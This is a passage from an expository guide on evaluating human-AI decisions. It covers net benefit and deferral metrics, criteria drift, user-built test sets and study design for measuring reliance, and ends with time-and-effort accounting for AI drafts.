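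Job titles can also mislead. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online crowd workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI's advice, from a 2023 version of GPT-4, was right 80% of the time. With AI help, the tutors scored between 70% and 73% and the crowd workers between 74% and 77%, depending on how the advice was presented. Chen and colleagues call this a paradox of expertise, in which the tutors did worse because they overrode good advice.

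The data do not fully support that reading. Without AI, the tutors scored 70% and the crowd workers 71%, so the tutors had no measurable advantage at this task. The difference in how much AI helped each group was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, the tutors were wrong less often than the crowd workers, so their caution might have been an advantage with a less accurate AI.

*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. It proposes that AI narrows skill gaps on tasks that need little judgment and widens them on tasks that need a lot, because only experts can frame the problem well and spot a plausible but useless answer. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small observational study, fits this idea. In it, 20 professionals thought aloud while they used an AI agent to analyse data. Experts broke up the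 agent's plans and questioned its output, whereas novices tended to accept what it produced. Expertise had more effect on whether the work was valid and its author could defend it than on whether it looked complete, so an evaluator who scored only completeness would have missed most of the benefit of expertise.

The users who follow an AI's advice most may not be the ones who view it most favourably. In the investment decisions studied in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), less expert participants moved further toward the AI's advice, but more expert participants gave it higher ratings for moral trust. The practical approach is to test each person's unaided skill on the actual task, then measure the effect of AI on separate cases and report it for each skill level.

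### Pricing misses and false alarms

Turning a need into a metric starts with the decision. Suppose that a hospital wants AI to flag scans that may show a lung clot and, for simplicity, that physicians treat every flagged patient. Four results are possible: the patient gets needed treatment, misses needed treatment, gets unnecessary treatment or correctly goes without treatment. The hospital tests two models on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a clot.

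| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clots found | 80 | 70 |
| Clots missed | 20 | 30 |
| False alarms | 200 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 91% |

Y is far more accurate. X finds ten more clots but also raises 140 more false alarms. Which is better depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with a false alarm. Further testing can't answer that, so the evaluator has to ask people, for example, "How many patients would you treat unnecessarily to avoid missing one clot?" We call the answer k.

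Some people find it easier to say how likely a clot would have to be before they wanted treatment. If the chance of a clot is p, leaving the patient untreated risks a loss of k with probability p, and treating risks a loss of 1 with probability 1 − p. Treatment is therefore worthwhile when pk > 1 − p, or p > 1/(k + 1). Someone who answers k = 9 should want treatment at any chance above 10%, and someone who answers k = 20 at any chance above about 5%. If a person's stated threshold doesn't match their k, the evaluator should talk the question through with them again.

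Death rates can inform the answer. An untreated clot kills more than 30% of patients and a treated one fewer than 10%, so missing 100 clots leads to at least 20 extra deaths. If unnecessary treatment killed one patient in 100 (an invented figure), k would be at least 20 for someone who counted only deaths. People may also count bleeding, anxiety, cost and the beds that other patients need.

Net benefit, a measure common in research on medical prediction, turns k into a score:

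net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n)/k

TP (true positives) is the number of clots found, FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms, and n is the number of scans. Each clot found adds one point and each false alarm subtracts 1/k of a point. Flagging nobody scores zero. The table also includes flagging everybody, which finds all 100 clots and raises 900 false alarms.

| One miss is as bad as | Model X | Model Y | Flag every scan |
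|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | −0.120 | 0.010 | −0.800 |
| 9 false alarms | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.000 |
| 14 false alarms | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.036 |
| 20 false alarms | 0.070 | 0.067 | 0.055 |
| 50 false alarms | 0.076 | 0.069 | 0.082 |

Y's score of 0.063 at k = 9 is worth the same as finding 63 clots per 1,000 scans with no false alarms. The models tie at k = 14, because X finds ten more clots than Y and raises 14 more false alarms for each one. Y is better at lower values of k and X at higher ones, until k passes 35, when the hospital would do better to treat everybody than to use either model. If that conclusion seems absurd, the person who gave such a high k has probably forgotten some of the harm that false alarms do.

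The first row, where a miss and a false alarm count equally (k = 1), corresponds to accuracy. Y leads by 0.13, which is the 13-percentage-point difference between the models' accuracies. Choosing a model by accuracy therefore assumes k = 1, which few patients with a possible lung clot would accept. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) identifies this equal treatment of different failures as a common hidden assumption in machine-learning research.

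Developers can make most models raise more or fewer flags by changing the level of suspicion that triggers one, so buyers should test each model at the setting that suits the chosen k. They should also be cautious about the tie at k = 14, because it depends on a difference of only ten clots. If X had found five more clots than Y, with the same false alarms, the tie would have come at k = 28.

In practice, physicians won't act on every flag. Once a trial has recorded their final decisions with and without AI, the evaluator can score both sets using the same formula and the same k.

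### When a model may withhold its answer

Many organisations use deferral, so that a model answers only when it is confident. Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*, give the example of customer support. Passing a request to a human agent costs something, but misunderstanding the request and sending the customer down the wrong path is worse. They score a model by its average value per case:

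V = (1 − ρ)(α − w(1 − α))

Here ρ is the share of cases where the model withholds an answer, α is its accuracy on the rest, and w is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. (Sayin and colleagues write k for w, but their k differs from the k in net benefit.) A case without an answer from the model scores zero because a person handles it as before. A model with a negative score is worse than no model.

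Suppose a model answers 85% of all requests correctly. If it withholds the 30% of answers with the lowest confidence, 95% of the rest are correct.

| Cost of a wrong answer (w) | Answers everything | Withholds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 10 | −0.65 | 0.32 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, there is no reason to withhold any, and the score equals the model's accuracy. Sayin and colleagues conclude that people who rank models by accuracy are implicitly setting w to zero, treating a wrong answer as no worse than passing the case to a person.

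The formula also shows when a model should answer. If its confidence c is well calibrated, answering has an expected value of c − w(1 − c), which is positive when c is above w/(w + 1). With w = 4, the model should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, following correct advice gained half a point compared with working alone, and following wrong advice lost one and a half, so w was 3 and the threshold was 75%. If the stated confidence is unreliable, the model will answer in the wrong cases. Sayin and colleagues found that simple, well-calibrated models could beat more complex ones for this reason.

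Scoring withheld cases as zero assumes that people handle them as they would have without the model, but withholding can change people's behaviour, at least when the AI only advises. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised either every time or only some of the time. They chose at random when the AI withheld advice and kept the quality of the advice the same, so any difference came from people's reaction to selective advice.

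When the AI sometimes withheld advice, participants who considered themselves expert accepted more of the advice they did receive, while those who rated their expertise low tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' reaction to having to reconcile the AI's view with their own less often. They measured perceived expertise, so the result may not apply to qualified professionals. Even so, the same policy of withholding advice could be worth more to some users than to others, and V can't capture that difference.

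### Criteria that change as people see cases

So far, k and w have stood for settled preferences, but people often discover what they want only when they see a model's output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. Its nine participants, who all had coding experience, used EvalGen, a tool that helps users write automatic checks for a language model. The model had to pick out the names of people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets.

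While marking outputs good or bad, five participants wanted to add criteria because they had met a new kind of mistake. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Participants had to mark some outputs to work out the criteria they needed for marking. One regretted writing criteria first and recommended making everyone look at 20 examples before writing any.

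Some drift is an improvement. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant scoring medical cases by blood loss added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more serious for a child than for an adult. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) found logical flaws in their own scoring rules when they applied them to real writing.

Other changes just lower the standard to what the model can do. The relaxed rule about proper nouns may have been more realistic, or the participants may have got used to the model's mistakes. Szymanski and colleagues had experts, lay users and language models write criteria before and after seeing a model's answers. Afterwards, all three groups converged on features present in the answers. Someone who sees only the answers may never think to ask for something they all lack.

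It therefore makes sense to collect criteria at both points and record the reason for each change. "A child can die from this much blood loss" is a good reason to revise a criterion, but "the model never does this" is a poor one. After a change, people should re-mark the earlier cases. One EvalGen user twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with previous marks, and marking this way makes the marks look more reliable than they are. Once the criteria have settled, the evaluator should stop changing them and compare the models on cases nobody has used in development.

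### Test sets that users build

Some needs are easier to show with examples than to express as a rule or a ratio. In *Kaleidoscope* (2023), Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues built a tool that lets people turn examples into tests without programming. They tried it on models that flag abusive comments on Reddit, a site with more than two million forums, each with its own rules about what is acceptable.

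A moderator who wants to know whether a model catches insults against moderators can search for "mods" and pick a few relevant comments. The tool finds others with similar meanings, including some that never use the word, and the moderator decides which ones to include. In the researchers' example, this produced 187 comments, and the model flagged only 34% of them.

Where the test examples come from can change the result considerably. The researchers also tested whether a model would flag political comments in a humour forum that bans them. It missed 99% and 86% of two sets of artificial sentences built from templates, but only 66% of the real comments collected with Kaleidoscope. Moderators who saw only the template results would therefore have underestimated the model. The researchers suggest that real political comments in that forum are more often aggressive, which makes them easier to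 flag.

Users can also test for unequal treatment, for example by replacing "Jewish" with "Asian" in a set of abusive comments and checking whether the model's output changes. This isolates the effect of one word, but it can produce sentences nobody would write. Comparing separate sets of real comments avoids that problem, though any difference might have another cause, such as the comments' length. In a study with ten Reddit users and three moderators, participants' ideas of what they were testing became broader or more precise as they found new examples, so the tool supports useful criteria drift. However, the tool can't find examples of a problem that is absent from the data.

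*Project Kaleidoscope* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an unrelated tool from Singapore's government technology agency. Product teams define their own criteria and either upload test questions or generate them for different kinds of user. People mark a sample of the answers, and language models mark the rest only if their marks on the sample agree well enough with the human ones. In a three-week pilot, users complained that the generated questions contained too many unusual cases, and the developers changed the mix.

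The default requirement for agreement is weak, since a language model needs only a macro F1 score above 0.5 to qualify. This score measures how well the model finds the cases that deserve each mark without including others, averaged over the possible marks. On a pass-or-fail criterion where half the cases deserve each mark, tossing a coin would score about 0.5. Tan and colleagues say that the threshold does not guarantee correctness and encourage teams to choose their own. For a high-risk decision, a team should choose a much higher threshold.

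Both tools check only a model's output, so they suit early screening better than a final choice.

### When groups disagree

Suppose patients in the lung-clot example say that one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, and hospital managers say nine. Patients should then prefer X and managers Y. The most informative evaluation would report both rankings and the tie between X and Y at 14 false alarms per miss, so that whoever makes the choice has to do it openly.

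The result of averaging depends on what the evaluator averages. Averaging the two values of k, 20 and 9, gives 14.5, which favours X. Averaging each model's net benefit for the two groups favours Y, by 0.065 to 0.064. The results differ because averaging net benefit treats finding a clot as worth the same to both groups and lets the harm of a false alarm vary, while averaging k does the reverse. The evaluator can also weight the groups differently, but should then say who set the weights and whether a modest change to them would reverse the result.

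Another option is to set minimum standards. If patients insist that a model find at least 75 of the 100 clots, only X qualifies, and if managers allow at most 100 false alarms, only Y does. If both rules apply, the hospital should buy neither model. This is a legitimate outcome, and developers can learn from it what they need to improve. Minimums also suit needs that people don't want to trade at all, such as the right to contest a decision, which they shouldn't lose because a model finds a few more clots.

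Groups may agree on such conditions even when they disagree about quality. In *Where is this coming from?*, Balloli, Erickson and colleagues (2026) held focus groups about an AI tool that answers questions about pregnancy and birth. The 24 participants included people who were pregnant or had recently given birth, clinicians, and health workers such as doulas, who support women through birth. They disagreed about what makes information credible, but all three groups wanted to see where an answer came from and to have some recourse if the tool failed.

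Every exercise of this kind leaves some people out. Balloli and colleagues recruited through Facebook groups and email lists and met participants on Zoom, which excludes people with poor internet access. Vereschak and colleagues interviewed seven people who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions, four of whom had a background in computer science or engineering. In the hospital example, the people easiest to overlook are patients who never get a scan because false alarms have filled the treatment beds. An evaluator should list the groups nobody consulted and check whether the answers those groups might plausibly give would change the ranking.

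### Unstable and self-serving answers

The formula is precise, but it depends on answers that may be unreliable. Someone who says 9 today might say 15 tomorrow, or give a different number if the question mentions deaths instead of survivors. Criteria drift suggests that this worry is justified. Choosing models by accuracy doesn't avoid the problem, because it sets k to 1 without asking anyone.

The answers also don't need to be precise. A patient who answers "somewhere between 15 and 30" prefers X throughout that range. Someone who says "between 10 and 20" has no clear preference between the models, and the evaluator should report that instead of pressing for a single figure. Asking the same people again after they work through some real cases will show how much their answers change.

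Self-interest is harder to deal with. A hospital that pays for follow-up treatment has a reason to exaggerate the harm of false alarms, and a company selling the AI has a reason to play down that harm. Even developers who don't intend to mislead may have different priorities from everyone else. Vereschak and colleagues cite research in which people who worked on AI gave less importance to values associated with responsible AI than the general public did.

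Evaluators can limit the opportunity by collecting and publishing each group's range for k before anyone sees how the models performed. They can also compare the k people state with the k their decisions imply. A hospital that claims k = 9 but already treats patients with a 5% chance of a clot is acting as if k were at least 19. The hospital should have to explain the difference, but its existing practice isn't necessarily right, since habit and fear of lawsuits also shape it.

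## Designing a study that can answer the question

To find out whether AI helps, an evaluator needs scores for people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, on comparable cases marked in the same way. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) reported all three in *From Tool to Teammate*. They gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases each, along with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own diagnosis with the physician's. The physicians who marked the answers did not know whether a person or the AI had written them.

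| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary reference material | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

### Which groups to compare

Without the bottom row, for the AI alone, a reader would conclude that a physician with AI is the best available option. The top row, for physicians without AI, shows that the AI helped them. Without it, a reader would see only that assisted physicians scored slightly below the AI. That difference was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the physicians made the AI's answers worse.

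The AI's own score is usually easy to get, because the evaluator can mark the advice that participants saw. But the AI and the participants need to have done the same task. Everett and colleagues asked physicians for three next steps, but their AI listed seven. They marked only its first three, although nobody had prompted it to put the best ones first.

The top row comes from the initial answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's opinion. This removes the need to recruit another group, but people who know that help is coming may try less hard, which would exaggerate the benefit of the AI. Randomly assigning some participants to a separate group that never sees the AI avoids this problem.

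Courts can rarely let an AI decide alone, even in an experiment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make much of the comparison with AI-alone decisions anyway. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, the researchers randomized whether a judge at a bail hearing saw a recommendation from a formula based on age and criminal history. The judge then either released the arrested person without payment or required cash bail.

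When a judge demands bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. An evaluator can still compare judges with and without advice if cases are assigned to them at random. Suppose each group of judges hears 1,000 cases. Without advice they release 700 people, of whom 600 stay out of trouble. With advice they release 720, of whom 630 do. Some unknown number N of each 1,000 defendants would stay out of trouble if released, and N should be about the same for both groups because the cases were assigned at random. The judges therefore demanded bail unnecessarily N − 600 times without advice and N − 630 times with it, a difference of 30 whatever N is. The number of people who got into trouble after release also fell from 100 without advice to 90 with it, so the advice prevented 40 errors in total.

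When the formula would have released someone but the judge did not, the outcome of following the formula is unknown, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst results for the formula alone that are consistent with the data. In Dane County, the recommendations did not make judges more accurate. Always following them would have caused more errors than the judges made in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, largely because the formula recommended bail too often.

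### Whether people decide first

In a sequential design, participants record an initial decision, see the advice and then make a final decision. In a concurrent design, they see the advice together with the case. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a sequential design. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction and explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted. Finally, they predicted and rated their confidence again. The question about features helps distinguish people who rejected the advice from people who never read it.

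Recording people's initial decisions shows who changed their mind. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), it also lets researchers compare the final decisions with the best possible combination of the person's judgment and the AI's. Raees and Papangelis found sequential designs in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed and concurrent designs in four, so some experiments used both.

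A concurrent design can show only the average influence of advice. If 20% of people working alone choose a certain wrong answer, and 50% do when the AI recommends it, the advice has raised that share by 30 percentage points. Researchers can't tell which of the people who followed the recommendation would have chosen that answer without it.

The drawback of the sequential design is that committing to an answer can change what people do next. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output at once, and eight recorded their own diagnoses first. Those eight then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. On the findings least open to dispute, the radiologists who saw the output at once were slightly more accurate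 when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports a result that seems to show the opposite. In an online experiment, 130 people tried two well-known puzzles that most people are tempted to answer wrongly. People without AI scored 33%, people who could consult ChatGPT from the start scored 49%, and people who could first answer alone scored 67%. The last group also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions. But ChatGPT's answers were always right, so using it more could only help, and the experiment can't show whether answering first protects people from bad advice. Participants could also skip the first answer, and those who gave one had more time with the puzzle.

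In Everett and colleagues' trial, whether physicians answered before or after the AI made no significant difference to their overall scores, but it did affect the AI's answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. Even so, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases the researchers sampled, compared with 3% when the AI had not been given a physician's answers. An evaluator who wants an independent second opinion should generate the advice before giving the AI the initial decision.

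A study should ideally test the arrangement that people will use. If a hospital plans to show advice immediately, a sequential study alone would test a different arrangement. The hospital could assign some physicians to each design, using the concurrent group to estimate the effect on diagnoses and the sequential group to study who follows the advice.

### Experts and novices

Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices and two used people who knew the subject or worked with AI. The experiments averaged 309 participants, which is easy to reach with online workers but very hard with radiologists. Seven used a simulated AI, whose errors may be quite different from a real one's.

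Experiments with novices can show that an effect exists and is worth testing on experts. They are also a cheap way to find confusing instructions. But a hospital can't use them to predict how often its physicians will accept wrong advice, because physicians make different mistakes, have established habits and are accountable for the result. In their analysis of experiments with generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, though the two groups may also have done different tasks.

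Experts also differ in how often they defer to AI. The veterinary radiologists adopted the AI's view in about 5% of disagreements, while the endoscopists in the Barrett's trial did so in 34%. The AI systems and tasks were different, so this is little evidence that one profession is less willing to accept AI advice. It does suggest that results from one group of specialists are unlikely to predict another's well, and that the last study before a system goes into use needs to test the intended users doing their own work.

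### What participants need to know

Saying that people relied too much on AI implies that they should have decided differently. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that this criticism is fair only if participants had enough information to work out the better decision. Of the 39 studies they examined that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, only ten gave participants that information in at least one version of the experiment.

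One of their examples is an imagined experiment on booking flights. A participant gains $0.50 for booking a flight that leaves on time and loses $1 for booking one that is delayed. Turning down a punctual flight loses $0.50, and turning down a delayed one gains $0.80. If the chance of delay is p, booking has an expected value of 0.5(1 − p) − p, and turning the flight down has an expected value of 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p). Booking is better when p is below about 36%. Participants who don't know these payoffs may consider the two errors equally bad and book whenever p is below 50%. Researchers would mark them wrong for booking when p is 40%, although they made a sensible choice with the information they had.

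Participants also need the base rate, here the share of all flights that are delayed. Suppose an AI that correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones predicts a delay. If half of all flights are delayed, the prediction has an 80% chance of being right, and the participant should turn the flight down. If only 10% are delayed, the AI will flag 80 delayed flights and 180 punctual ones out of every 1,000. A flagged flight has only a 31% chance of delay, and the participant should book it despite the warning. Someone who knows only that the AI is "80% accurate" can't tell these situations apart. If the AI also displays its confidence as a probability, participants need to know which event that probability refers to.

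Hullman and colleagues recommend using the same rule to pay participants and to judge them, which 25 of the 39 studies did not do. They also point out that people learn from being told the outcome after each case, so they have more information for later decisions than for earlier ones. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can simulate an ideal participant with and without the advice. If the advice hardly helps even the ideal participant, the study is unlikely to show much about how well real people use it.

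Real physicians seldom know exact payoffs or base rates, so an experiment that supplies them is artificial. A study that doesn't supply them can still show that AI made decisions more accurate, but it can't show that the people without AI reasoned badly.

### Tasks and ratings that mislead

Researchers sometimes replace the real decision with a proxy task, an easier exercise that they hope will give the same result. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was correct for 75% of the meals and explained its answers with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

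In the proxy task, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would say. In the real task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. People in the proxy task trusted and preferred the AI that gave similar meals, while those in the real task trusted and preferred the one that listed ingredients. But Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong in the real task, people answered correctly only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists they preferred, compared with 63% with similar meals.

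The same experiment shows how much the result depends on the comparison. People scored 74% with AI advice and explanations, well above the 46% they scored without AI but slightly below the 75% they could have scored by accepting every recommendation.

That work is from 2020, but ratings and behaviour still diverge with current chatbots. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with a chatbot, discuss it with another person, or receive no advice. Participants rated the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. In another experiment, cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. Ratings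 are still worth collecting because people may refuse to use a system they dislike.

### Errors in the recorded truth

Evaluators count advice as wrong when it differs from the recorded truth, so mistakes in the record distort measured reliance. The distortion can be large when the AI is accurate. For example, an AI that is right in 95% of 2,000 yes-or-no cases gives wrong advice in 100. If the record is also wrong in 5% of cases, spread evenly across the AI's right and wrong answers, 95 pieces of correct advice will look wrong and five pieces of wrong advice will look right. Half of the 190 pieces of advice that look wrong will then be correct. If people accept 90% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice, the study will find that they accept 60% of the advice it counts as wrong, twice the true rate.

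A record can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, give the example of judges who release young defendants despite high risk scores. The scores predict re-arrest, which is common among the young, but judges may also consider young defendants less culpable. An evaluator who uses re-arrest as the ground truth would count many of these releases as underreliance. Social workers overrode a child-welfare tool partly because it predicted placement in foster care within two years, whereas they were worried about immediate danger to the child.

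Acting on good advice can make it look wrong. If a social worker heeds a warning and gets the family help that prevents abuse, the record will show a warning and no abuse, just as it would after a false alarm. Guerdan and colleagues call this an intervention effect.

Evaluators can reduce these problems by choosing cases with independent confirmation, such as the tissue samples in the Barrett's trial, or by having several experts label the cases without seeing the AI's output. Fogliato and colleagues used the majority opinion of 10 to 13 radiologists, who often disagreed, so they also analysed the less disputed findings separately. Using such a subset makes the results more trustworthy but leaves out many of the hard cases where advice could matter most.

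### How much wrong advice a study needs

A good AI makes few mistakes, which makes it hard to study how people respond to them. If 50 people judge 20 cases each with a 95% accurate model, they make 1,000 decisions but see wrong advice only about 50 times. Suppose they accept it half the time. The standard error, which measures how far the result would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points.

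The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 36% to 64%. If the evaluator splits the participants between two interfaces, each group sees wrong advice about 25 times, and the acceptance rates have to differ by about 28 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

The true uncertainty may be greater. If all 50 people judge the same 20 cases, the wrong advice may all concern a single case, and the study would then show only how people respond to that one mistake. Answers from the same person also tend to be alike. If each person sees m pieces of wrong advice and responses from the same person have a correlation of r, the evaluator should multiply the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)r). The table shows the result for 50 people when r is 0.2.

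| Wrong advice per person | Total observations | Standard error if answers are independent | Standard error if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7.1 points | 7.1 points |
| 3 | 150 | 4.1 points | 4.8 points |
| 5 | 250 | 3.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 500 | 2.2 points | 3.7 points |

Adding cases where the AI is wrong therefore helps, though each one helps less than the one before. It also changes what participants learn about the AI. Someone who notices five mistakes in 20 cases will reasonably treat it as 75% accurate. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report advice from a 2025 research seminar to include three mistakes in a set of 20 images, because more could quickly destroy trust. The seminar left open whether to tell participants the AI's real accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95%. Telling them 95% and then showing three errors in 20 would misinform them about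 the AI's accuracy and make it unfair to judge their choices.

Afterwards, the evaluator can reweight the results to match the AI's normal error rate. Suppose participants see wrong advice in a quarter of cases and end up right 90% of the time when the advice is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Their raw accuracy is 82.5%. With a 95% accurate AI, the estimate becomes

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%.

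This corrects for the mix of cases but not for its effect on participants' behaviour. People who had seen the AI fail less often might have trusted it more. If they had then been right 96% of the time when its advice was right and 45% of the time when its advice was wrong, their overall accuracy would have been about 93.5%.

Researchers can check for this by showing a second group advice with the AI's normal error rate. That group will see too little wrong advice to give a good measure of overreliance, but plenty of correct advice. If it accepts correct advice much more often than the main group does, the extra mistakes have made the main group suspicious, and reweighting won't fix the estimate.

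### Simulated users

Because recruiting people is slow and expensive, some researchers have tried using language models as participants. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared these simulated users with the 50 people in an earlier experiment. Participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with more or less certainty, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

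The best simulated user missed the human reliance rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. It also misjudged how much reliance differed between subjects, such as law and mathematics, by 8.3 points. Repeating the experiment with new people would produce an expected error of about 3.5 points. Assuming that reliance was the same in every subject would have produced an error of 4.6 points, so the simulated user was less accurate than that assumption. When the AI sounded unsure about college mathematics, 15% of people relied on it, compared with 83% for one simulated user and 0% for three others.

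Wang and Hu tested fairly old open models. Newer ones may do better, but a more capable model doesn't necessarily behave more like a person. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites evidence that models with stronger reasoning come closer to the theoretically best choice than to what people choose. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) likewise describes language models as consistent and rational, unlike people. A simulated user that spots errors people miss would make a dangerous interface look safe.

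The evidence is more favourable in simpler settings. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models reproduced many well-known human behaviours, mostly in tasks with clear rules and little ambiguity. For now, simulated users seem good enough for rehearsing a study and finding unclear instructions, but not for estimating how often people will follow bad advice.

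### Records from real use

When a controlled trial is impossible, evaluators can sometimes learn from the logs of a system already in use. The main danger is that users choose when to consult the AI. If physicians open it only for puzzling cases, their results may look worse with the AI than without it, even if it helps. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method works on these logs only if the recorded facts about each case explain why the advice appeared in some cases and not others.

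This is more believable when a rule or timetable determined who saw the advice. Hospitals may introduce a system on different dates, or the system may flag only cases above a confidence threshold. Fogliato and colleagues' AI flagged findings at 60% confidence or more. Radiologists who saw its output immediately reported 48% of the findings with 60% to 65% confidence, but only 20% of those with 55% to 59%. Findings just above and just below the threshold should be similar, so the flag probably caused most of the gap. Among radiologists who made a decision before seeing the output, the figures were 40% and 25%. An evaluator could make the same comparison with hospital logs, although it would show only how physicians respond to cases near the threshold.

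Organisations can also plan for better records. Before launch, a hospital can run the AI and store its advice without showing it to anyone, which gives results for the physicians alone and the AI alone on the same patients. After launch, the software can ask physicians for an initial decision before showing them the AI's advice in a small random sample of cases. The lung-clot records lacked these initial decisions, and collecting them for even one scan in 50 would have helped.

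## Measuring time and effort

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each ask an AI system for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' accounts. Writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes. The first analyst checks the draft against the accounts, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second likes the draft and sends it after six minutes. Measured by time alone, the second analyst looks far more efficient, but someone else will have to find the wrong figures and deal with any problems they have caused.

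Efficiency is the results obtained for the time, effort and money spent, so timing has to continue until someone can safely use the result. That includes time spent writing the request, waiting for the AI, checking its output, redoing bad work and repairing errors that the checks missed. Time per case usually leaves out these repairs, which often fall to a colleague or a customer.

### What the usual measures leave out

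| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | Minutes from receiving a case to handing in a decision | Errors, and the later work of repairing them |
| Time to accept or override | Minutes from seeing the advice to following or rejecting it | Work before the advice, and whether a quick answer was confident or careless |
| Correct decisions per hour | Right decisions divided by hours worked | The number and cost of wrong decisions |
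| Mental workload rating | How demanding people found the work | How long it took and how good it was |
| Cost per acceptable result | All spending divided by the number of usable results | Harm from bad results that passed as acceptable |

Correct decisions per hour combines speed and accuracy in one measure, but it can hide a large increase in harmful errors. Suppose a physician gets 9 of 10 decisions right in an hour without AI, and 12 of 15 with it. Correct decisions rise by a third, but wrong ones triple.

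Workload ratings usually come from a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, which asks about mental demand, time pressure and effort. They can reveal benefits that completion times don't, such as a radiologist finishing at the same hour but less tired. But work can also feel easier because people have stopped checking the AI's output, so low workload ratings should be reported with accuracy.

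Research on human-AI decisions has mostly measured outcomes other than time and effort. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 100 papers, in which participants typically predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, guessed someone's income or spotted fake reviews. Researchers can time these tasks but can't count later rework, because nobody acts on the answers. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies and notes that most papers on explanations still measure understanding, trust and performance. Time has become a main outcome mostly in separate research on generative AI at work, and many of those studies measure the time taken better than the quality of the work.

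### Expected time for an AI draft

Suppose a person asks an AI for a draft and spends r minutes reviewing it. The draft is good with probability p, and the person then uses it. If the draft is bad, the person misses the problem with probability m. Otherwise they throw the draft away and do the work themselves in t minutes. A bad draft that gets through costs c minutes later on. The expected time is

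r + (1 − p)(1 − m)t + (1 − p)mc.

The first term covers the review, the second covers redoing bad drafts the person catches, and the third covers repairing the damage from those they miss. The table compares an expert who misses 5% of bad drafts with a novice who misses 50%, using r = 15, p = 0.5, t = 60 and c = 120 for both.

| Minutes per task | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 15 | 15 |
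| Redoing bad drafts | 28.5 | 15 |
| **Time on the clock** | **43.5** | **30** |
| Later repair of missed errors | 3 | 30 |
| **Expected total** | **46.5** | **60** |

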